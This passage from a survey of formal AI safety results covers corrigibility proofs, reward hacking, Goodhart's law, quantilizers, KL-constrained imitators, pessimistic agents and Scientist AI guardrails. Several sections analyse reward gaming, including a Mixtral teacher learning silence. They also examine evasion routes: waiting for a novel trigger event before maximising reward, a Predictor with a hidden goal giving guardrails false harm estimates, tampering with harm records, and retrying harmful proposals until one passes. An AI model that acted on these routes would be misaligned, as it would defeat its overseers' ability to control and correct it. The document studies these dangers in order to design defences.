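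The guarantee is much weaker for an assistant that acts over many rounds. A choice that loses points now might gain more later, so the proof requires each net gain to exceed the most that all later rounds could contribute. With these weights, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.0075, so the assistant would almost ignore the next round. Better weights could raise this limit to only 0.05 for the same c_min. Nayebi's formula gives 0.2, but it doesn't account for the fact that a larger weight on low impact requires larger weights on the three objectives above it. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards of more patient agents, but the same cap in every round would also shrink the net gains, and the proof would still fail once the discount factor reached 1/2.

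Even at 0.05, each additional round makes the error multiplier about 20 times larger, so after ten rounds it is about 540 billion times the one-round multiplier. The multi-round guarantee that people benefit is weaker still. It requires the expected task score to be at least B, the highest possible score, after every safe history. If the expected score is exactly B, the allowed error is zero.

The framework simply requires new agents to inherit the five objectives unchanged. Nayebi also considers attackers who rewrite an agent's code, and proves that no algorithm can tell, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof builds an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program halts, much like HaltHarm, so it too leaves open whether a particular agent is safe.

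Nayebi makes an exception for a limited number of steps. He proposes simulating the agent repeatedly, adding random noise to protect private data, and certifying the agent as safe if the estimated failure rate is below 1/4. He presents this as an efficient test of whether the probability of failure within the limit is *zero*, but an agent that fails one run in ten would normally pass. Sampling can support a weaker claim. If an agent completes 30,000 independent runs without failing, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, provided the simulation resembles the situations the agent will meet.

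### What each score takes for granted

Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five scores accurately. That description fits some scores much better than others. Deference is the easiest to define, since a developer can record whether the assistant waited for approval. Nayebi suggests measuring it by the probability that a language model assigns to a token that makes it stop. Scoring switch access requires a world model accurate enough to predict whether the switch would still work after each action. Scoring low impact requires a list of goals that the assistant should leave attainable. The smallest possible penalty must also not be too small, because a penalty of 0.01 would need a weight above 200 to outweigh the task.

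Truthfulness is the hardest to score. In the game, a statement counts as true or false according to the state of the world, which neither the assistant nor the human can fully see. Nayebi proposes checking statements against retrieved documents and using tests such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers. These methods are reasonable for claims that somebody has already checked, but they help much less with what only the assistant has observed, such as whether the code it wrote contains a hidden flaw. Reliably scoring such statements would require overseers to have already solved a large part of the problem of supervising a more capable system.

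The proof replaces every false statement the assistant makes with a true one, so it also assumes that the assistant knows which of its statements are true. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a backup is complete. If it reports that the backup is complete, the human approves a task that scores 1 if the report is true and −1 if it is false. If it stays silent, the human refuses and the task scores 0. If the other scores are the same either way, speaking has an expected score of 6 × 0.98 + 0.98 = 6.86. Silence scores 6, because an assistant that makes no statements counts as truthful. The best policy is therefore to speak, even though the report is false one time in a hundred, so the theorem's guarantee that every message is true fails even without any learning error.

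A truthfulness score based on the facts penalises honest mistakes as lies, though most people would be happy with an assistant that is right 99% of the time and believes what it tells them. Scoring belief instead would require developers to find out what the assistant believes. Raising the weight on truthfulness makes the assistant say less, and if it says nothing, the human must decide without the information that made asking worthwhile. True statements can also mislead. Nayebi recognises that a truthful assistant can still omit something crucial, and relies on the low-impact score to limit the damage.

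## What is proved about imperfectly specified objectives

Nayebi's guarantees allow only a tiny error in the learned scores. Many people in AI safety fear more generally that a capable agent pursuing a slightly wrong objective will bring about a terrible result. Researchers have proved versions of the claim that pursuing a misspecified objective *can* make things worse, and also of the claim that it *will*, but the proofs of the second claim need much stronger assumptions.

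### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose objective omits some of what a person values. The person always wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes share limited resources, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The agent maximizes a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

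Suppose a recommender system divides 16 units of users' attention between posts that earn money and posts that improve well-being. The levels of revenue and well-being are each log₂ of the units spent on them, so doubling the units raises the level by 1. True utility is the sum of the two levels, and the proxy is the revenue level alone.

| Units for revenue | Units for well-being | Proxy | True utility |
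|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2.00 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 15.75 | 0.25 | 3.98 | 1.98 |
| 15.999 | 1/1,024 | 4.00 | −6.00 |

Up to the even split, the proxy and true utility rise together. After that, each further gain in revenue is smaller and requires a larger loss of well-being. If a rule reserves one unit for well-being, the agent stops at a utility of 3.91, which is worse than where it started but not disastrous. If well-being has no floor, utility falls without limit, although the proxy never exceeds 4.

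The general theorem has two corresponding conditions. First, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute brings utility down to u or lower.

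The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the agent can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score, so its utility must be below u. An agent that maximises the proxy reaches a score at least as high, so its final state must also have utility below u.

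Without compactness, leaving an attribute out of the proxy can be harmless. Suppose utility is 2x + y, x + y cannot exceed 10, and the proxy is x. Each unit the agent moves from y to x raises utility by 1. The guarantee of failure therefore depends on something like diminishing returns, which is plausible for most things people value. Even then the loss may be modest. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. An agent that maximises the sum of only two attributes raises them to about 7.07 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

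Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that several remedies work in their model. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the rest correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the example above, all 16 units are in use, so this agent could not do anything.

Another remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the agent can waste resources, it might ruin well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts, so the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. An agent that wastes nothing and moves slowly enough is safer, because the person can keep setting the proxy to whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resource. At the start of the example, an extra unit of resource adds three times as much utility through revenue as through well-being, so the person names revenue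 and stops the agent at the even split. With more attributes, the person can name the most and least valuable ones at each update while the agent holds the others fixed. This process converges to the best possible state.

The person has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, and the agent has to let the person change its proxy. The remedy for a misspecified objective therefore depends on some of the control that the shutdown theorems give reason to doubt.

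### Proxies that reverse a preference

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether improving a policy according to a proxy reward could ever make it worse according to the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected values of policy π under two reward functions. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

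In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot either cleans or doesn't clean each room, because whenever one set of clean rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, its true value is at least as high.

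That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but is worth less (0.5 against 1).

The same thing happens in every finite Markov decision process. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If policies can vary these frequencies slightly in every possible direction, some small change will raise a policy's value under one reward function and lower it under another, unless both values increase in exactly the same directions or one never changes. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are therefore unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same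 value.

This result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain a policy together with all its small variations. Finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies, do avoid it. For any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to that reward function. The "almost" comes from a correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). If the action frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line, every non-trivial reward function either rises or falls along it, so any two are either equivalent or hackable. Restricting the policies to a finite set also doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy is safe. The attic-only proxy is hackable even when the robot is limited to its eight deterministic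 policies.

A hackable proxy can fail, but it does not have to. Suppose a proxy assigns a value of 1 each to cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and 0.9 to cleaning the kitchen. It is hackable over stochastic policies because it ranks cleaning the attic 95% of the time above always cleaning the kitchen. But the policy that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized", but that conclusion goes further than the theorem. Whether optimising a particular proxy is safe depends on which policies the training process reaches.

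An agent with the right reward function can make the same kind of mistake if its model of the world is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that it avoids them. Under a more tolerant definition, the agent can avoid them by planning only a limited number of steps ahead.

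### Versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the proxy M as the true goal G plus an error. It models optimisation as keeping only the options with M above a threshold m, and examines what happens as m rises.

| Version | Options that pass a rising threshold |
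|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average of G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | G approaches its minimum |

Suppose a measure is the sum of the goal and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with variances of 3 and 1. If only the options that score above a large threshold m are kept, their average goal value is about 0.75m. With a threshold of 20, the average is about 15, although the correlation between the measure and the goal among these options has fallen to roughly 0.17. Optimising the measure has worked very well, even though it now gives little information about which of the remaining options are better.

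The outcome is worse if the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not. A heavy tail means that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. A very high score is then almost always due to a very large error. If the error is independent of the goal, strong optimisation selects options that are hardly better than average.

If large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, the outcome can be even worse. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal averages 1 over all options but, with one choice of tail for the error, only about 0.0001 among options scoring above 100. A somewhat lighter tail lowers that average to about 0.000001. This worse result from a lighter tail complicates the usual rule that optimisation becomes less useful, and eventually harmful, as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws that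 rule from earlier results.

Even with normal distributions, a better score can mean a worse result. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. If instead the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 9 and their covariance is −2, the same formula gives an average goal of about −m/6, which falls as m rises. Goodhart's law therefore holds for some distributions but not all. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, which would help show where the law applies.

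Some proxies are simple enough that we can prove what an agent that fully optimises them will do, rather than only what it might do. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a model that is rewarded for surface features of its answers to legal questions. The paper proves that non-committal answers are optimal if the proxy has no penalty for abstaining. In its experiment, training raised the proxy score but not the accuracy of the answers. The proof applies only to proxies that lack this penalty.

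### Bad enough to be a catastrophe

A worse outcome may still be better than having no AI. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares the result with that of a base policy, such as typical human driving. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy does. The cleaning proxy that slightly undervalues the kitchen is not hackable in this sense.

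Some recent work looks for proxies and training methods that meet this kind of standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against all the proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, instead of just one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures how much true reward a language model loses by training on a proxy, and uses the result to explain why combining several reward models helps.

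*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference values to distinguish catastrophes from minor harms such as a broken vase. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft world where random blocks replace a city that somebody spent years building. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it falls below the baseline by at least a fraction η of the difference between the two values. In the paper's grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

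The same researchers had already proved a "will" theorem about catastrophe, using a different definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. For its expected performance to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about people's true preferences:

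(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here p is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, using the outcome for which this average is highest. The number v is slightly more than the average true reward from a capable agent with an unrelated goal. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

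That much information would fit on any phone. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent would need terabytes to specify one safe outcome, with perhaps millions or billions of outcomes to specify. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte with V at 0.5, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A much smaller p could also make the requirement impractically large, but nobody has measured v or p for a real system.

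The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people dislike one blackout provides no information about whether they dislike another. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, and p is then the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping helps little, because similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. Their argument is more convincing for narrow groups than for broad ones. If "the lights stay on" were a single group that a capable agent could almost always reach, a few bits might be enough.

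Another theorem shows that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it only moderately. None of these theorems shows that a misspecified objective would lead to human extinction, which is a much stronger claim.

### Behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Since people can't write down everything they want, an agent might infer their preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine those preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The opposite planner, −p, treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce identical behaviour.

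Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. A rational person would do this if tea were worth 1 and coffee 0. An anti-rational person, who always chooses the worst option, would do it if tea were worth −1 and coffee 0, and an agent that believed this description would serve coffee. Someone acting from habit might do it without preferring either. If each description covers the person's whole policy, all three predict the same choice in every situation, so observing more choices can't show which is correct.

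Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So if an agent makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

The usual response to having many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R. The habit explanation does even better. Running any planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself, and the habit explanation is that program with a few symbols added. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could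 design one in which the right answer is a single symbol.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation is considerably longer, because it has to separate preferences from biases, for example by specifying how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. They leave this as a conjecture, but the result about R and −R does not depend on it.

A normative assumption settles the matter. This is a premise about what people want or how rational they are that observation can't supply. Assuming that people always choose what is best for them rules out the anti-rational tea drinker, but it also means counting every mistake as a preference. A common alternative is to assume that people choose better options more often. This allows for random mistakes but leads to wrong inferences from systematic ones. In the office supplies game described earlier, the robot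 could learn from the human's choice only because it assumed the human was trying to maximise their shared reward.

Looking inside the decision process can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call is consistent with two motives that are opposites in this hand. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. We would still have to assume that its variables represent what their names suggest.

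People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they presumably share many such assumptions. Developers can give an AI similar assumptions, for instance that people's statements about what they want are mostly true, so the theorem does not imply that an AI will misread people. But an AI with a wrong assumption may still predict everything people do, and then further observation will not correct the assumption.

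## How far the harm done by a cautious agent can be bounded

Developers who can't write down the right objective can still limit how hard an agent pursues the wrong one. Several designs do this and come with a proof that the resulting harm stays below some bound. The bound is always relative to a reference point, such as a person's ordinary behaviour or a set of hypotheses about the world, and the protection it gives depends on how good that reference point is.

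### Choosing at random from the best tenth

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted policy, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by its own objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates quantilizers with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose a trusted trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, and that doing so is very profitable. A maximiser would cause one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the most profitable tenth of what the trader might do. Even if every crash-causing action is in that tenth, the chance of picking one is only 1 in 100,000.

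The general proof is just as short. Let T(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm a does, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest, so it takes a with probability P(a) of at most T(a)/q. Therefore

expected harm = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ T(a)c(a),

and the last sum is the trusted policy's own expected harm. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

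Taylor also proved that no agent with the same guarantee can do better on its objective than a quantilizer. If an agent took some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted policy, that action might cause all the harm, and the guarantee would fail. An agent within that limit does best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

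The bound covers a single decision, and it weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes many decisions separately. Suppose the trusted policy tosses a coin each minute to decide whether to buy or sell a share, and the agent has q = 0.5. The agent always takes whichever action scores higher on its objective, which doubles that action's probability from 0.5 to 1. Over 20 minutes, though, the probability of one particular sequence of trades rises from about one in a million to 1. If only that sequence does harm, for instance by setting off other traders' software, the expected harm is about a million times what it would be under the trusted policy, instead of at most twice.

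The agent could instead rank whole 20-minute plans and pick from the top half. This restores the factor of 2 but loses most of the benefit. If the objective awards one point for each correct choice, the trusted policy averages 10 points, the minute-by-minute quantilizer gets 20, and the whole-plan quantilizer averages about 11.8. Quantilizing each decision separately keeps the factor for total harm at 1/q when the decisions are independent and the total is the sum of the harm from each, but someone has to know that the harm adds up in this way.

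### When the trusted policy is risky

If the trusted policy has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might have a 1 in 2 chance, and with q = 0.05 the bound is 100%, so disaster could be certain. A subtler problem arises when ordinary actions do a lot of harm that hidden benefits offset, because the quantilizer may keep the harm and lose the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer's loss can be bounded. An action's hidden value is its true value minus its score on the objective. Suppose hidden value averages −1 under the trusted policy. If no action has a hidden value above 0, a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 10. If hidden values can reach 5, nine tenths of the actions might be at 5 and the top-ranked tenth, from which the quantilizer chooses, at −55, which still averages −1.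 If hidden value has no upper limit, neither does the loss, and only imitating the trusted policy keeps any guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In all three, an agent that maximised the proxy gamed it. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward, for example, leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat these maximisers on every task, but a q = 0.01 quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. In pinball, the one task where the theory gives a useful guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This suggests that the gains can be small, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trained agents only approximated a quantilizer.

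Quantilizing is most promising for tasks where doing moderately better than a person is enough. Even then, *When to use quantilization* points out that people must have put everything important into either the objective or the demonstrations.

### Staying close to an imitator

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions could come from. An obvious source is a model trained to predict what people do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that developers were already using such models in this way. The developers trained a language model to predict text, then trained it to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

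The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. Roughly, it is how many bits of evidence the agent's actions give an observer, on average, that they came from the agent and not the imitator. If the agent always takes an action that the imitator would take only one time in eight, the divergence is 3 bits.

Even if an imitator is close to a person, an agent that stays close to the imitator can be far from the person. Suppose the person never deletes backups, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule out deletion and gives it a probability of 1%. By the measure that training reduces, the imitator is only about 0.015 bits from the person. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes deletes backups.

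Cohen and colleagues prove that a capable agent can exploit this. Their idealised imitator treats every program as a possible description of human behaviour, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Adding an instruction to maximise reward after some event E that has never happened might make a program 30 bits longer. The longer program starts with about a billionth of the original's weight, and observation can't reduce that ratio before E, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. After E, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about a billionth to maximising reward from then on, even if no human would ever do it. An agent with a total allowance of 30 bits can wait for E and then maximise reward for as long as it runs.

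The proof requires E to have a short description, but simple events that have never happened before keep happening. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

A quantilizer that ranks whole plans is much more restricted. With q = 0.1, its divergence is at most 3.3 bits, and it is at most ten times as likely as the imitator to choose the reward-maximising plan. A limit this tight also rules out most of the improvement developers want.

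To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies, which Mixtral also wrote, had positive sentiment. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a safe 0.5. Becoming silent used most of an allowance of about 14 bits, and staying silent used almost no more. With twice the allowance, the silence was nearly complete, and another model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons.

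The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple, which must be true for the theorem to establish a general danger. The proof also assumes an ideal imitator, which no real language model is.

The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one plausible model gives deleting the backups a probability of zero, so does the imitator. When the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, it asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person.

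The chance of asking falls towards zero, but it may fall slowly. The proof guarantees only that the cubes of these chances have a finite sum. A chance of 1/√t at step t would meet that condition and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also say that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

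*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same caution to an agent's beliefs about the world. The agent assigns a probability to each of its world models and updates these probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across those models.

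| World model | Weight | Value of a routine plan | Value of a bold plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

An ordinary agent that averages over the models values the bold plan at 0.79 and the routine one at 0.49, so it prefers the bold plan. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B and also chooses the bold plan. With β = 0.95, it has to consider C as well and chooses the routine plan.

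Such an agent would explore very little, so it also has a mentor who can act for it. The agent is more likely to ask the mentor to act when the mentor's approach might be worth much more than the worst-case value of the agent's own plan, and it always asks when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

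the agent will never be the one to cause E for the first time. Here w is the initial weight of the true world model. The number c compares that weight with the weight of a second model, which is identical to the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Since no observation can tell the two apart before E, the second model always keeps its share. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the second model into account, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent does something else or asks the mentor.

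Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The theorem covers every event that a program of limited complexity could recognise, but the β required depends on the event. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a failure probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A more complicated event usually has a smaller c and so requires an even higher β.

A corollary relevant to instrumental convergence is that, with the same probability, an event that has never happened is of no use to the agent as a means to reward. If no agent has yet disabled its off switch, a pessimistic enough agent expects no benefit from being the first. Unfortunately, the theorem applies to first cures as well as first catastrophes, so the agent may leave both to its mentor. The theorem therefore protects people only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause the catastrophe.

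In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking the mentor for help. For example, if heads pays 1, tails pays 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time and so does better than the mentor. But Cohen and Hutter prove nothing about how long this takes, and they note that strong bounds are impossible in general environments, where one wrong step may be irreversible.

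The guarantee also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. The agent can meet this assumption by considering a huge class of programs, but then nobody can compute the weights. A class small enough to make the computation feasible probably leaves out the true world.

### A bound on the probability of harm

A guardrail can use the same kind of pessimism to check actions that another agent proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. Nobody knows which member that is, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's estimate.

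Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 given the evidence, and predict that an action will do harm with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 50%. The weighted average is 6.2%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold that used this average would allow the action. The cautious estimate is 50%, so a guardrail that uses it blocks the action.

The guardrail would block every action if it considered every conceivable theory, so it considers only the plausible ones. A theory qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The third theory above qualifies if α is at most 0.1. The theorem is that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

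The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, 1 divided by the true theory's probability never rises on average as evidence comes in. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never falls that low, the true theory always qualifies, so the highest estimate among the qualifying theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

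Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options for a reward, and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. The true theory was one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked little. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average, sometimes a little better or worse.

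The threshold applies to each action, so small risks accumulate here too. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of dying. The agent often died at that threshold even when the guardrail was given the true theory.

For the bound to be usable, the true theory must be among the candidates, and the system must be able to compute their probabilities and represent harm as something it can predict. An agent might also search for actions whose harm a learned estimator underestimates, or tamper with the records of harm and so mislead the guardrail. Until the first tampering, "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the evidence equally well, so a cautious enough guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt, as long as the true theory counts tampering as harm.

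### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes building such a guardrail with Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain the world without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it, citing the harm bound, and suggested using it to check other AI systems' actions. That June, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop AI that is safe by design. The following January, he told Fortune (2026) that his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

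LawZero's formal case followed in July, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three parts:

- A preparation step turns most of the training text into records of who said what. "This drug is safe" becomes a claim that a particular person made, and whether the drug is safe becomes a separate question. People's goals then serve as evidence about people, and the system has less reason to adopt them.
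- A Predictor learns to estimate the probability that statements are true. Nothing that happens after it gives an answer may affect its training, so training never rewards an answer for its consequences.
- Ordinary, auditable code decides what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of specified harms compared with staying silent. If abstaining carries a 1% chance of harm and answering carries 2%, the odds roughly double. The code withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold.

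The Predictor itself might have a hidden goal and deliberately give the guardrail false estimates of harm. Under the assumptions of the 2026 theorem, training has only a small probability of producing a Predictor that would do more than a set amount of harm with the guardrail in place. To get past the guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are very rare among possible Predictors, and that training doesn't directly reward finding them.

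The main question is how rare dangerous Predictors are. If a dangerous Predictor had to be wrong on 100 questions independently, with a 1 in 10 chance each time, the probability would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But one simple rule, such as "be honest until E happens", could produce all 100 errors together. The result about imitators showed that rules like this can keep around a billionth of the weight under a preference for short programs. A billionth may be acceptable, but it is far larger than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody has measured which figure is closer for a real training process.

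The theorem also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would predict from the training data, whereas the 2024 bound concerned the true probability. If the data contain no evidence that a new compound is toxic, an honest Predictor may approve it without counting as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes, as well as deliberate misuse. They specify what the preparation step must achieve but give no algorithm for it, so the argument applies to a class of possible systems rather than a finished one.

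Their guardrail compares a single estimate with a threshold, which is less cautious than using the committee's highest estimate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests restoring that caution by having the Predictor report a range and judging an answer by the upper end. The system could then release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

Even a good predictor may make a poor guardrail. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent whose action fails the check gets feedback and proposes another, until one passes or it runs out of attempts. This can help an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also gives a bad one more chances. If each harmful proposal had an independent 1% chance of passing, a bad agent would have a 39% chance of getting one through in 50 attempts. *On the Impossibility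 of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) describes a further dilemma, in which a guardrail weaker than the agent can't reliably catch everything, while an equally capable one may make the untrusted agent unnecessary.

### What each bound costs

| Design | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The trusted policy does little harm | Expected harm at most 1/q times the trusted policy's | The best plans, especially over many steps |
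| Agent kept close to a pessimistic imitator | The true description of the person is among the plausible models | At least as close to the person as to the imitator | Strongly superhuman behaviour; pauses to ask for help |
| Pessimistic agent | The true world is among its models; the mentor is safe | Probably never the first to cause a given event | Useful novelty; the mentor's time |
| Cautious harm estimate | The true theory is among the candidates | Probably never underestimates the risk of an action | Safe actions that one plausible theory condemns |
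| Scientist AI Predictor | Dangerous Predictors are rare and training does not favour them | Training is unlikely to produce one | Training on outcomes; answers the guardrail withholds |

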